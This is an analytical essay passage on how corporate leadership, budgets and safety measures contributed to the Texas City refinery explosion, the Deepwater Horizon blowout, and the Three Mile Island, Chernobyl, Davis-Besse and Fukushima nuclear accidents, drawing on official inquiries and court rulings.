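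It is also unclear whether financial pressure strengthens or weakens a leader's personal influence. In the disaster study, the chief executive's background mattered most at companies where pressure to meet earnings targets was intense, unions were weaker, or the chief executive had more power over the board. In Qian and colleagues' study, by contrast, a cautious chief executive made less difference after a downgrade. The two studies examined different traits and kinds of pressure, so both may be right, but they give little basis for predicting what a worried chief executive would do when money is tight.

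Executives' beliefs could matter more for disasters than for the injuries in these records. A company with 50 injuries a year soon learns from its logs if its executives are too optimistic. Catastrophes are too rare for a company to learn this way, so p will depend on the executives' judgement and on whom they choose to listen to.

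## Inquiries into Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

Company records can link injuries to budgets and incentives, but they contain little evidence of what executives knew or thought. Accident investigators can learn more because they read internal emails and question the people who wrote them. Two of the best-documented accidents involved BP. Its Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, and a well it was drilling from the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out in 2010. Before each accident, BP's chief executive at the time had said the company would improve safety.

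### How the refinery exploded

On the morning of 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City restarted a tall tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. They pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let it out stayed closed, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The liquid was normally about six and a half feet deep (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007, summary). By 1 p.m. it had reached 158 feet, but the gauge in the control room showed less than nine feet and falling. The gauge's settings came from a data sheet that probably dated from 1975. A high-level alarm also failed.

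The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced open three relief valves lower down. These valves emptied into a drum with a tall stack that was open to the air. In just under two minutes, about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack, nearly enough to fill a tanker truck. The liquid evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, the closest 121 feet from the drum. BP had put the trailers there because the spot was convenient for maintenance work on another unit. Company policy required managers to clear non-essential people from the area before a startup, but they did not.

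### From the tower back to the budget

The operators made mistakes, but the investigators also found that equipment, staffing and money helped explain why those mistakes were so easy to make and why they killed so many people.

A flare, which burns off escaping vapour, would have been much safer than an open stack. Amoco, which owned the refinery until its merger with BP, required refineries to phase out open stacks when they made major changes. In 1997, however, Amoco replaced the old drum and stack with similar ones. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether the line should be large enough to serve this unit too. Money was tight and future regulations were uncertain, so a refinery manager told them to keep to the approved project and take the $150,000 saving from a smaller line. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that a flare would have prevented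 the accident or made it much less severe.

The accident cost more than $1.5 billion, or 10,000 times the saving on the pipe. By the calculation used earlier, the larger pipe was worth buying if it removed more than a one in 10,000 chance of such a loss. Connecting the unit would have cost more than the pipe alone, but even at $15 million it would have been worthwhile if it removed more than a one in 100 chance. Nobody could have known the exact loss in advance, but the unit had a record of serious incidents. Between 1994 and 2004, its old drum and stack and the similar ones that replaced them were involved in eight, six of which released clouds of flammable vapour at or near ground level. The refinery investigated only three of the eight.

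After budget cuts in 1999, the refinery also reduced the area's control-room operators from two to one, and it later gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. By the day of the explosion, the operator on duty had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five or six hours a night. The investigators estimated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep over that time. The supervisor left the refinery that morning, and nobody with experience of the unit took over.

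Between 1998 and 2004, BP cut the Texas City refinery's training staff from 28 to eight and halved the training department's budget. The department had asked for simulators so that operators could practise handling emergencies, but managers objected to the cost. After the explosion, the head of training wrote that the money it would cost could have bought several simulators for every unit in the refinery.

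Some of these decisions can be traced to the top of the company. In 1999, BP's chief executive, John Browne, set a target of cutting business units' cash costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level. Texas City came close to meeting it. In one year, the refinery cut its capital spending on safe operation and on legal requirements for health, safety and the environment by 45%. Refinery managers could limit the effect of such a target. One BP refinery manager thought it was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full.

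The Texas City refinery was in decline before BP took it over. An internal analysis in 2002 found that its capital spending had fallen by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and its maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999. Amoco owned the refinery for most of that time. BP's executives took over a run-down plant and then cut its budget again.

### What BP's executives had heard

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP executives in London received repeated warnings about the Texas City refinery. In 2002, a new director of BP's sites in the area described the refinery's equipment as "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study found more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years and warned of a possible major accident. BP's vice-president for refining asked how the refinery had got into such a poor state, which suggests concern. The follow-up analysis attributed its condition to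 a decade of lower maintenance spending. That October, however, the vice-president told refinery managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode", and managers at Texas City looked for new savings.

Three serious accidents at the Texas City refinery in 2004 killed three people and caused a $30 million fire. When the head of BP's refining and marketing business visited that July, the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate. They also presented a goal of reducing maintenance spending, because a benchmarking firm had found that Texas City spent 25% more than similar refineries. Their strategy was to rely on people and procedures where possible instead of buying new equipment, although they acknowledged that this left a shrinking margin for human error.

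Later in 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The refinery's manager objected that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored.

The manager had also hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to find out what was wrong with the refinery's safety culture. Its consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They reported in January 2005 that they had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. They thought that the manager was strongly committed to safety, but that the lack of money to deal with severe hazards undermined this commitment. Most employees saw the unsafe conditions as proof that production and cost-cutting mattered more than safety.

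The refinery's business plan of 15 March 2005 listed as a key risk that someone would be killed at Texas City in the next 12 to 18 months. The explosion came eight days later. In February, the refinery's managers had presented the consultants' main findings to two BP vice-presidents. Many people at the refinery therefore believed it was dangerous, but the site lacked enough money and authority to act on that belief.

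Total maintenance spending at BP's Texas City refinery rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004. But the investigators found that much of the increase paid for breakdowns, unplanned shutdowns and environmental requirements, so it did less to prevent further failures than one might expect from its size.

### Why a good injury rate reassured them

BP's vice-president for health and safety in refining told the investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. This is the clearest evidence that BP's false confidence in its injury rate affected a decision.

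Other figures should have caused concern. Leaks and similar releases at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79%. Personal safety was improving as process safety got worse, which is stronger evidence that the two differ than the near-zero correlation in the US nuclear data.

Injury rates also measure disasters poorly. The standard US rate leaves out deaths. BP's version included them but counted each death as one injury. At a site where people work four million hours a year, one death would raise BP's rate by 0.05 per 200,000 hours, the same as a cut that needed stitches.

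BP's bonus scheme also rewarded the wrong safety measure. At the refinery, cost measures made up 50% of the bonus formula and safety made up 10%, and for 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. The refinery's process safety manager said that staff had completed fewer process safety tasks since the company removed them from the formula in 2003. In 2004, a separate programme produced 48,000 observations of how people worked. Like the feedback programmes that reduced minor injuries in trials, it did not usually examine equipment or management decisions.

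After three accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, Browne told staff that the company would learn the lessons. In 2004, three of BP's process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on those lessons, warning that figures such as days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that a number of BP's managers, including senior executives, knew or understood little about the lessons. The people who set the budgets either did not have this knowledge or did not use it.

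The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, known as the Baker panel after its chair, former US secretary of state James Baker, gives a fairly sympathetic account of why executives concentrated on personal safety. Regulators required companies to report injury figures, and oil companies used them to compare themselves with one another. Road accidents were also by far the most common cause of death in BP's operations, accounting for 70% of employee and contractor deaths in 2003, so BP introduced a company-wide driving standard. An executive who wanted to save as many lives as possible in the following year could reasonably have started there. The mistake was to treat success in preventing road accidents and falls as evidence that hazards such as corroded pipes were under control.

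### Two inquiries with different tasks

The Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, interviewed 370 people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents in its investigation of the Texas City explosion. It concluded that organisational and safety deficiencies "at all levels of the BP Corporation" had caused the disaster. The root causes it listed included failures by BP's board of directors and senior executives. The directors had not overseen the prevention of major accidents effectively, and the executives had not provided enough resources and had made process safety worse by cutting budgets.

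BP set up and paid for the Baker panel after an urgent recommendation from the Chemical Safety Board. The panel's 11 members examined safety management and culture at all five of BP's US refineries. Under their charter, they were not to assign blame for past events or duplicate the search for the root causes of the Texas City explosion. BP could comment on factual accuracy before publication, but the panel alone decided its conclusions.

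The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that BP had not provided effective leadership on process safety and had not always made sure that the refineries had adequate resources. The panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety projects for budgetary or cost reasons.

That caution leaves open whether BP was to blame. Documents in the other inquiry provide some evidence, showing that people at the refinery turned down a larger flare line and simulators at least partly to save money. They do not show that an executive in London expected a particular cut to kill people and ordered it anyway. Don Holmstrom, who led the federal investigation, said that executives had cut spending without assessing how this would affect safety. An executive can fail in that way while sincerely believing that the company is safe,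 and the Baker panel thought that BP's executives did believe this.

The panel also judged Browne personally. He was well known for his leadership on climate change, and the panel thought, in hindsight, that the refineries would probably have performed better if he had shown a comparable commitment to process safety. This may well be right, but the panel had no way to check how BP would have performed under a different chief executive.

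Before the accident, Browne had said little about process safety, in public or inside the company. In September 2006, he told the panel that it must have an "insistent, unfailing priority", and the panel noticed that his attitude had changed even between his two interviews. The accident seems to have changed his belief. A researcher who compared his views in 2006 with BP's earlier record would have found a very worried leader at a company that had already had a terrible accident.

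### Five refineries under the same executives

When the panel published its findings, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board responded that safety culture is "created at the top". The panel's comparison of the refineries supports this only in part. All five had the same chief executive and corporate management, but their safety cultures were very different.

The panel surveyed and interviewed workers at each refinery. The table shows the percentage of operators, the people who run the process units, who gave the unfavourable answer to each of five statements.

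| Statement (unfavourable answer) | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery management gives process safety a high priority through actions, not just slogans (disagree) | 12 | 17 | 16 | 29 | 54 |
| Operational pressures do not lead to cutting corners on process safety (disagree) | 11 | 19 | 28 | 35 | 49 |
| Short-term financial goals do not compromise the commitment to improve process safety (disagree) | 15 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 45 |
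| In my work group, process safety is secondary to production (agree) | 13 | 21 | 20 | 33 | 42 |
| The refinery's culture encourages people to raise process safety concerns (disagree) | 1 | 8 | 9 | 23 | 30 |

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel concluded that Cherry Point had a very positive, open and trusting environment, and that Carson's was generally good. It found that BP had not established such an environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, although Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving. Whiting's survey answers look closer to Carson's than to Texas City's, but some Whiting workers said in interviews that people sometimes did not report incidents because they feared the consequences.

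All five refineries had the same top executives at BP, so differences in top leadership cannot explain these results. The refineries' histories explain more. Cherry Point and Carson had belonged to the oil company ARCO until BP bought it in 2000, and the panel understood that their good cultures largely dated from before the purchase. BP can therefore take little credit for the culture at Cherry Point. Texas City and Whiting had come from Amoco. Toledo was the only one of the five that BP already owned in 1998, so a recent merger cannot explain why its operators gave the worst answers to every statement in the table.

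Local managers probably mattered too. In six years, Texas City had eight plant managers, Toledo five and Whiting four. Workers at Toledo told the panel that each new manager had different priorities, and that the refinery seemed to be a training ground for people on their way to other jobs. The panel thought this turnover had weakened the culture at all three sites. Senior executives can influence turnover, so this is one way they may affect some of a company's refineries more than others.

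The comparison does not rule out considerable influence by the executives. The panel found some of the same weaknesses at all five refineries, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious risks. Shared leadership could explain these common weaknesses, even if it cannot explain the differences between sites. Cherry Point had weaknesses too, as 41% of its maintenance technicians said that process safety came second to production in their work group.

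Managers also saw their refineries differently than operators did. At Toledo, 12% of operations managers disagreed that management gave process safety a high priority through its actions, compared with 54% of operators. An executive who spoke only to managers would have formed a much better impression of the refinery than one who also spoke to operators.

The survey came after the explosion, which may have made people at Texas City more critical, but that would not explain why Toledo did worse. The survey also compared cultures, not accident rates, so it cannot show that Cherry Point's better answers meant a lower risk of an explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links Texas City with a later fatal release and fire at the Toledo refinery. However, that fire happened in 2022, 16 years after the survey, which is too long for the survey to count as a prediction.

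### The Macondo well

Tony Hayward succeeded Browne in May 2007 and promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations. He could learn from the recent Texas City disaster and from the Baker panel's detailed advice, although that advice covered only refineries. BP began introducing a single system for managing its operations worldwide.

On 20 April 2010, BP lost control of Macondo, a deep-water well in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil and gas rose to the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from the drilling company Transocean, and exploded. Eleven workers died. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

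The crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well for another rig to bring into production later. Another contractor, Halliburton, had pumped cement to the bottom to keep the oil and gas in. To check the seal, the crew ran a negative pressure test, reducing the pressure inside the well and watching for signs of anything flowing in. If the cement had sealed the well, the pressure would have stayed at zero after they released it, but in the drill pipe it kept climbing back, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew found an explanation for this reading, got a better result from a different pipe and decided the well had passed. They then replaced heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, which removed the weight that had been holding back the oil and gas.

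In *Deep Water* (2011), a national commission appointed by President Obama examined the decisions behind the blowout. The well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. BP used six centralisers, devices that keep the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it, although Halliburton's modelling had indicated a need for 21. BP also sent home a team of specialists who could have checked the cement further. The companies did not wait for the results of a final laboratory test of the cement mixture, and the crew did not investigate the strange pressure reading further.

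The commission found that many such decisions had saved time and increased risk, whether or not anyone had intended to trade safety for time. Not all of them necessarily contributed to the blowout. The commission's larger criticism was that BP had no adequate way of checking that decisions made under pressure were safe, particularly when the risks of several decisions combined. Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief counsel, said at a hearing in November 2010 that his team had not found a case of someone consciously choosing money over safety. The Baker panel was similarly cautious about Texas City. In both cases, savings clearly went together with greater risk, but investigators could not show that anyone had knowingly accepted the risk for the savings.

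BP argued that several companies shared the blame. Its internal investigation, published in September 2010, identified eight failures and concluded that no single one had caused the disaster. The failures included weaknesses in Halliburton's cement, the misreading of the pressure test by BP and Transocean staff, and the failure of the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed that should have closed the well. The national commission also found fault with all three companies. In 2014, a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned 67% of the responsibility to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

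BP's argument complicates the claim that a chief executive's attitude determines how safe the work is. Only a few of the 126 people on the rig worked for BP, so Hayward's promises could affect the drilling crew's work only through BP's managers and its contracts with other companies. The argument does not excuse BP's executives, because they chose those contractors and controlled the schedule and the well's design.

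### What the visitors did not ask

On the afternoon of the blowout, two managers from BP and two from Transocean flew to the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. During their tour, they entered the drilling cabin while the crew was discussing the pressure test. One of the Transocean visitors sensed some confusion and suggested that the rig's senior managers stay behind to help. The visitors then continued their tour.

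The sociologist Andrew Hopkins analysed the visit in *Management Walk-Arounds* (2011). The visitors took safety seriously, but they concentrated on hazards that could cause slips, falls and similar injuries, and did not check how the crew was managing the danger of a blowout. Most of them knew enough about drilling to ask useful questions about the test. One later asked whether the test had gone well and received a thumbs-up. Hopkins points out that such a question invites a reassuring answer. The visitor could have asked what the readings were and how the crew had explained them.

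Hopkins's argument calls for some caution. A visiting manager who questions a technical job may confuse the crew about who is in charge, and the visitors might have accepted the same mistaken explanation as everyone else. Hindsight also makes the right question look more obvious than it was. But Hopkins's point is that managers with the time, the expertise and a sincere interest in safety spent hours on the rig without examining its most dangerous activity, which he can argue without showing that the visit would have prevented the blowout.

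The visit would count as good leadership by most of the measures in earlier research. Senior people took the time to visit the workplace, talked to the crew about safety and praised a good record. Workers who saw this might well have rated management highly in a survey, and that rating would have been fair on personal safety.

In its final volumes on the blowout, published in 2016, the Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had relied heavily on injury figures and lacked good measures of major accident risk. BP had therefore repeated the error behind Texas City in its offshore business, despite a new chief executive and two long inquiries. Transocean told its shareholders in 2011 that the year of the blowout had been its best ever for safety, because its overall injury measures had improved. It paid its executives safety bonuses on that basis, and after a public outcry they gave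 the money to a fund for the victims' families.

Sincere commitment is therefore not enough if leaders direct it at the wrong hazard. Executives may care deeply about the people who could die and still underestimate the chance of a disaster, because the figures they rely on cover falls and car crashes. Caring more may then lead only to more campaigns about those accidents. To correct the estimate, executives need reports on things like leaks, overdue inspections and failed tests, and someone senior who understands them. In 2007, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked BP to appoint a director with professional experience of refineries and process safety.

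## Inquiries into Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Davis-Besse and Fukushima

BP's executives relied on injury figures that did not measure the risk of an explosion. Before the best-known nuclear accidents, by contrast, engineers had described the specific danger, and their warnings had usually reached someone with the power to act. INPO lists Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Davis-Besse and Fukushima as the events that prompted its work on safety culture, and attributes the decisions that led to them to shared assumptions, values and beliefs. The inquiries partly support that view, but also blame reactor design, poor instruments and weak regulators.

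### The warning before Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators saw the water level rising in one part of the system and concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but very little radiation reached the public.

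President Carter appointed a commission on the Three Mile Island accident under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 the commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But their training had taught them to avoid letting in too much water, and more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes.

In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged. Five months later, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both plants' reactors, warned colleagues that the mistake could be very serious in other circumstances and urged the company to send plants clear instructions.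 Another department raised a technical doubt about those instructions, and managers had still not settled it when the Three Mile Island accident happened, 13 months after the engineer's warning.

The Kemeny commission criticised the NRC, the plant's owners and Babcock & Wilcox. It also thought the accident was partly due to a belief that nuclear plants were safe enough. That belief had become a conviction after many years in which the plants had harmed no member of the public, and people had stopped looking hard for weaknesses.

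The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached a similar verdict in 1980. Morrow and colleagues quote its conclusion that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems". Sorensen recounts that Rogovin's team also faulted the NRC for almost ignoring operator training and the management of utilities.

The engineer's warning stalled among specialists and middle managers, and neither inquiry found that a chief executive had read and rejected it. A worried chief executive could therefore have helped only by making sure that someone answered such messages.

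### Peer reviews that reach the chief executive

The Kemeny commission urged the industry to set its own safety standards and have independent evaluators check them. The utilities founded INPO before the end of 1979. INPO describes its work in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the two organisations prepared together. About every two years, a team visits each plant, alternating between a full peer review and a smaller visit whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 experts, many on loan from other utilities. The reviewers watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies and compare the plant with standards that often exceed legal requirements.

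After the smaller visits, INPO rates the plant from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person. The reviewers often add subjective comments so the utility can deal with a problem before it affects the plant's performance. INPO also evaluates each company's head office every six years. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO also sends its evaluations to the industry's collective insurer, which checks them for anything that could affect whether it insures a plant.

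INPO has taken its concerns above a company's executives at least once. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its corporate culture had to change. Within months the company's president resigned and its chief executive announced an early retirement.

This arrangement gives executives information about the hazardous system from people who understand it, which BP's executives lacked, and it doesn't depend on executives already being worried. It also gives other companies a reason to care. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, who leads INPO's work with the industry, said that a significant event at any nuclear plant creates problems for all of them. INPO teaches courses for company directors and, with the Massachusetts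 Institute of Technology, runs a four-week course on reactor technology for utility executives from outside the nuclear business.

The results look good, but it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. According to the NRC report, unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and far fewer plants now receive poor ratings. But the NRC also changed its regulation after 1979, and the sale of reactors to competitive companies gave owners a financial reason to keep them running well. INPO keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a bad review leads to improvement. Its board consists of chief executives of the utilities it evaluates. Gallier reports Place's view that these executives expect INPO to be demanding, but they could also make it less so.

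### How the account of Chernobyl changed

On 26 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could keep supplying electricity as it slowed down when a power surge destroyed the reactor. At the IAEA's meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts attributed the accident to an unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators and the people who had authorised the test. The IAEA's advisory group found this plausible but had no evidence for judging the rules themselves. Its report, which introduced the term "safety culture", therefore relied largely on the Soviet account.

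Six years later, after two Soviet committees had supplied more information, the group revised its conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). It now gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Under the test conditions, more steam in the core increased power, which produced more steam. The control rods, which should have stopped this, could briefly make it worse. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when the rod was fully raised, a 1.25-metre column of water sat beneath the graphite. When the rods started to descend in an emergency shutdown, graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and power there rose because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

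Engineers had discovered this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer for this type of reactor told the other plants about it and said the design would change. He did not change it, and the plants did not adopt the operating restrictions he recommended. The IAEA group reports that people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise, but they arose "in almost every detail" during the test.

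The group also withdrew several of the charges against the operators. It had said in 1986 that they broke a rule against running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. No document forbade them to run all eight main pumps at once, although the flow through some of the pumps was too high. They had switched off a signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped, but normal procedures required this at low power.

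The Chernobyl operators broke a rule by leaving too few control rods in the core, but the instruments that calculated the rod margin were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The operators also seem not to have known that raising so many rods could make an emergency shutdown dangerous.

The group did not completely clear the Chernobyl operators. They could not reach the planned power level, so they changed the test on the spot and ran it at 200 megawatts instead of 700. They also left the emergency cooling system switched off for much longer than necessary. The group thought this had not affected the accident but showed a poor attitude to safety.

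Authorities beyond the plant were also responsible. They had approved the reactor although it failed to meet many Soviet design requirements, and the regulator was neither independent nor able to enforce its rules against pressure to meet production targets. The IAEA says the revision shifted emphasis from the operating staff to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. The group still criticized Soviet safety culture, but now in the regulatory system as well as at the plants.

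The revised account supports the leadership claim better than the original did, because a senior engineer knew about the flaw and had a way to deal with it, but this did not lead to a safeguard. Better attitudes in the control room might have stopped this test, but they would not have changed the rods. The group could not prove that the rods triggered the final surge, but argued that this hardly mattered because a known flaw that could have destroyed the reactor should not have remained for three years.

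### Davis-Besse and the delayed inspection

Davis-Besse had another serious problem after the stuck valve of 1977. In this type of reactor, the control rods pass through nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel, and the cooling water contains boric acid. If a nozzle cracks, the acid can leak out and corrode the steel around it. In August 2001, the NRC issued a bulletin about cracked nozzles, and its staff prepared an order that would have required Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by 31 December. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, inspectors had already found cracks at every other US plant of the same design.

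The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, resisted the order, and the NRC agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. In March, workers found a hole in the lid. Nuclear Engineering International reported that acid had eaten through 165 millimetres of carbon steel, leaving only a thin layer of stainless steel. Engineers had not designed that layer to hold the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, considered this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

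The plant had shown signs of trouble for years. Workers had seen boric acid deposits on the lid during several refuelling shutdowns but had not removed all of them. Rust had clogged air filters inside the reactor building so often that staff were changing them every few days. Managers had also repeatedly postponed a modification, proposed in 1990, that would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean.

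FirstEnergy's investigators concluded that staff had thought a leak unlikely. Nuclear Engineering International reports that people at the plant knew nozzles would crack eventually, but expected to see the problem elsewhere first because their reactor was fairly new. The NRC replied that unacceptable events always have a low probability, and that the attitude at the plant had been closer to "can't happen" than to "unlikely".

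FirstEnergy's review also blamed management for concentrating on production and doing the minimum that regulations required. In 2006, its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that the government could prove that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001. The NRC might not have agreed to the delay if it had known the true condition of the lid.

The regulator's role is disputed. The NRC's inspector general found that staff allowed the delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for the whole commission that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC pointed out that the cracks were of the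 size and type its staff had predicted.

That defence is partly fair, but the main danger was the hole, which the staff had not predicted. The six weeks probably added little to corrosion that had gone on for years. The more serious failure was that neither the company nor the regulator had worked out what the acid and rust meant. INPO had been evaluating US plants for about two decades by then, and its peer reviews had not prevented this failure either.

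### TEPCO's estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. The operating reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down as designed, but the tsunami that followed flooded the site and disabled most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment. Without cooling, three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

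Three years before the 2011 Fukushima accident, the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated that a tsunami could reach the height of the one that caused it. In 2002, a Japanese government body had warned that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers had a subsidiary calculate how high a tsunami from such an earthquake could reach at the plant, and in March 2008 it gave them a maximum of about 15.7 metres. The reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO was then designing the plant's protection for a tsunami of less than 6 metres.

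The engineers took the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, in June 2008. They told him a sea wall could cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. At a second meeting in July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method behind the estimate. TEPCO built no new defences in the meantime. It gave the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

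Asking experts to check a surprising result was not unreasonable, and Muto denied at his trial that he had been putting the problem off. But TEPCO could have taken cheaper precautions during the study, such as fitting watertight doors or moving some of the backup power to higher ground. Its executives treated the question as purely one of accuracy, which left the plant exposed while the experts worked.

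Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa to investigate the Fukushima accident. In 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and concluded that TEPCO and the authorities could have foreseen and prevented it. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The commission blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and thought that replacing individuals would not solve the problem.

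A major factor in the Fukushima accident, according to the IAEA director general's 2015 report, was the widespread assumption in Japan that the country's nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. The Kemeny commission had described nearly the same conviction in the United States in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Regulators in both countries shared it, so it was not limited to a few executives. A new TEPCO board member who disagreed with it would have been disagreeing with most of the industry.

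### What the courts decided in 2025

State prosecutors had declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' review panel forced a criminal trial. The charge was professional negligence resulting in the deaths of more than 40 people, many of them hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. In March 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, another former head of TEPCO's nuclear business. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous year, which ended the case against him.

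TEPCO shareholders had also sued on the company's behalf. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court found that four former executives could have foreseen the danger and should have acted, and it ordered them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. In June 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned that decision, and the shareholders appealed.

The courts in both 2025 rulings decided a fairly narrow question about foreseeability. They found that the information available to the executives was not reliable enough to oblige them to stop the plant until they had protected it. Experts disagreed about the 2002 warning on which TEPCO had based its estimate, and the regulator had not required companies to design for it. The rulings do not establish that the executives were unaware of the estimate or that their response was wise.

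A danger can be worth guarding against even when it is too uncertain for a court to hold someone liable. Assuming a cost of 50 billion yen for protecting the plant and a loss of 13.3 trillion yen, the damages in the 2022 ruling, the calculation used earlier for companies' decisions implies that protection was worthwhile if it removed more than about a 0.4% chance of such a loss. The government body had estimated about a 6% chance of such an earthquake within 30 years in any particular part of the trench. An executive who thought this warning had only a one in ten chance of being sound would still have been left with about a 0.6% chance of the earthquake.

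The calculation assumes that the protection would have worked, which is uncertain. In 2022, in cases about the state's liability, the Supreme Court found that a sea wall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out. The actual earthquake was much larger than the one in the estimate, and much of the water came from a different direction. A month later, the Tokyo District Court concluded that watertight buildings and equipment rooms would probably have prevented the disaster. The parliamentary commission may therefore be right that the accident was preventable, even if the most obvious defence, a sea wall, would have failed.

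### The higher ground at Onagawa

Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about the same height. All three of its reactors shut down safely, and several hundred people who had lost their homes took shelter there. The table gives approximate figures from the two companies.

| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
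| Distance from the epicentre | 125 km | 180 km |
| Tsunami height that the company first assumed | 3 m | 3 m |
| Height of the main site above sea level | 14.8 m | 10 m |
| Company's accepted tsunami estimate before 2011 | 13.6 m | 6 m |
| Tsunami height in 2011 | 13 m | 13 m |

TEPCO and Tohoku Electric began with almost the same assumption about the largest tsunami but chose very different heights for their plants. At Fukushima, TEPCO cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, partly to reach solid rock and partly because pumping seawater to a lower site is cheaper. Tohoku Electric placed Onagawa nearly 12 metres above the tsunami it expected.

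Many accounts credit Yanosuke Hirai, a civil engineer and former vice-president of Tohoku Electric, with the height of the Onagawa nuclear plant's site. He served on the committee that advised the company on the site in the late 1960s. Hirai came from the region and knew of the great tsunami that struck it in 869. He is said to have insisted on 14.8 metres when colleagues thought about 12 would be enough.

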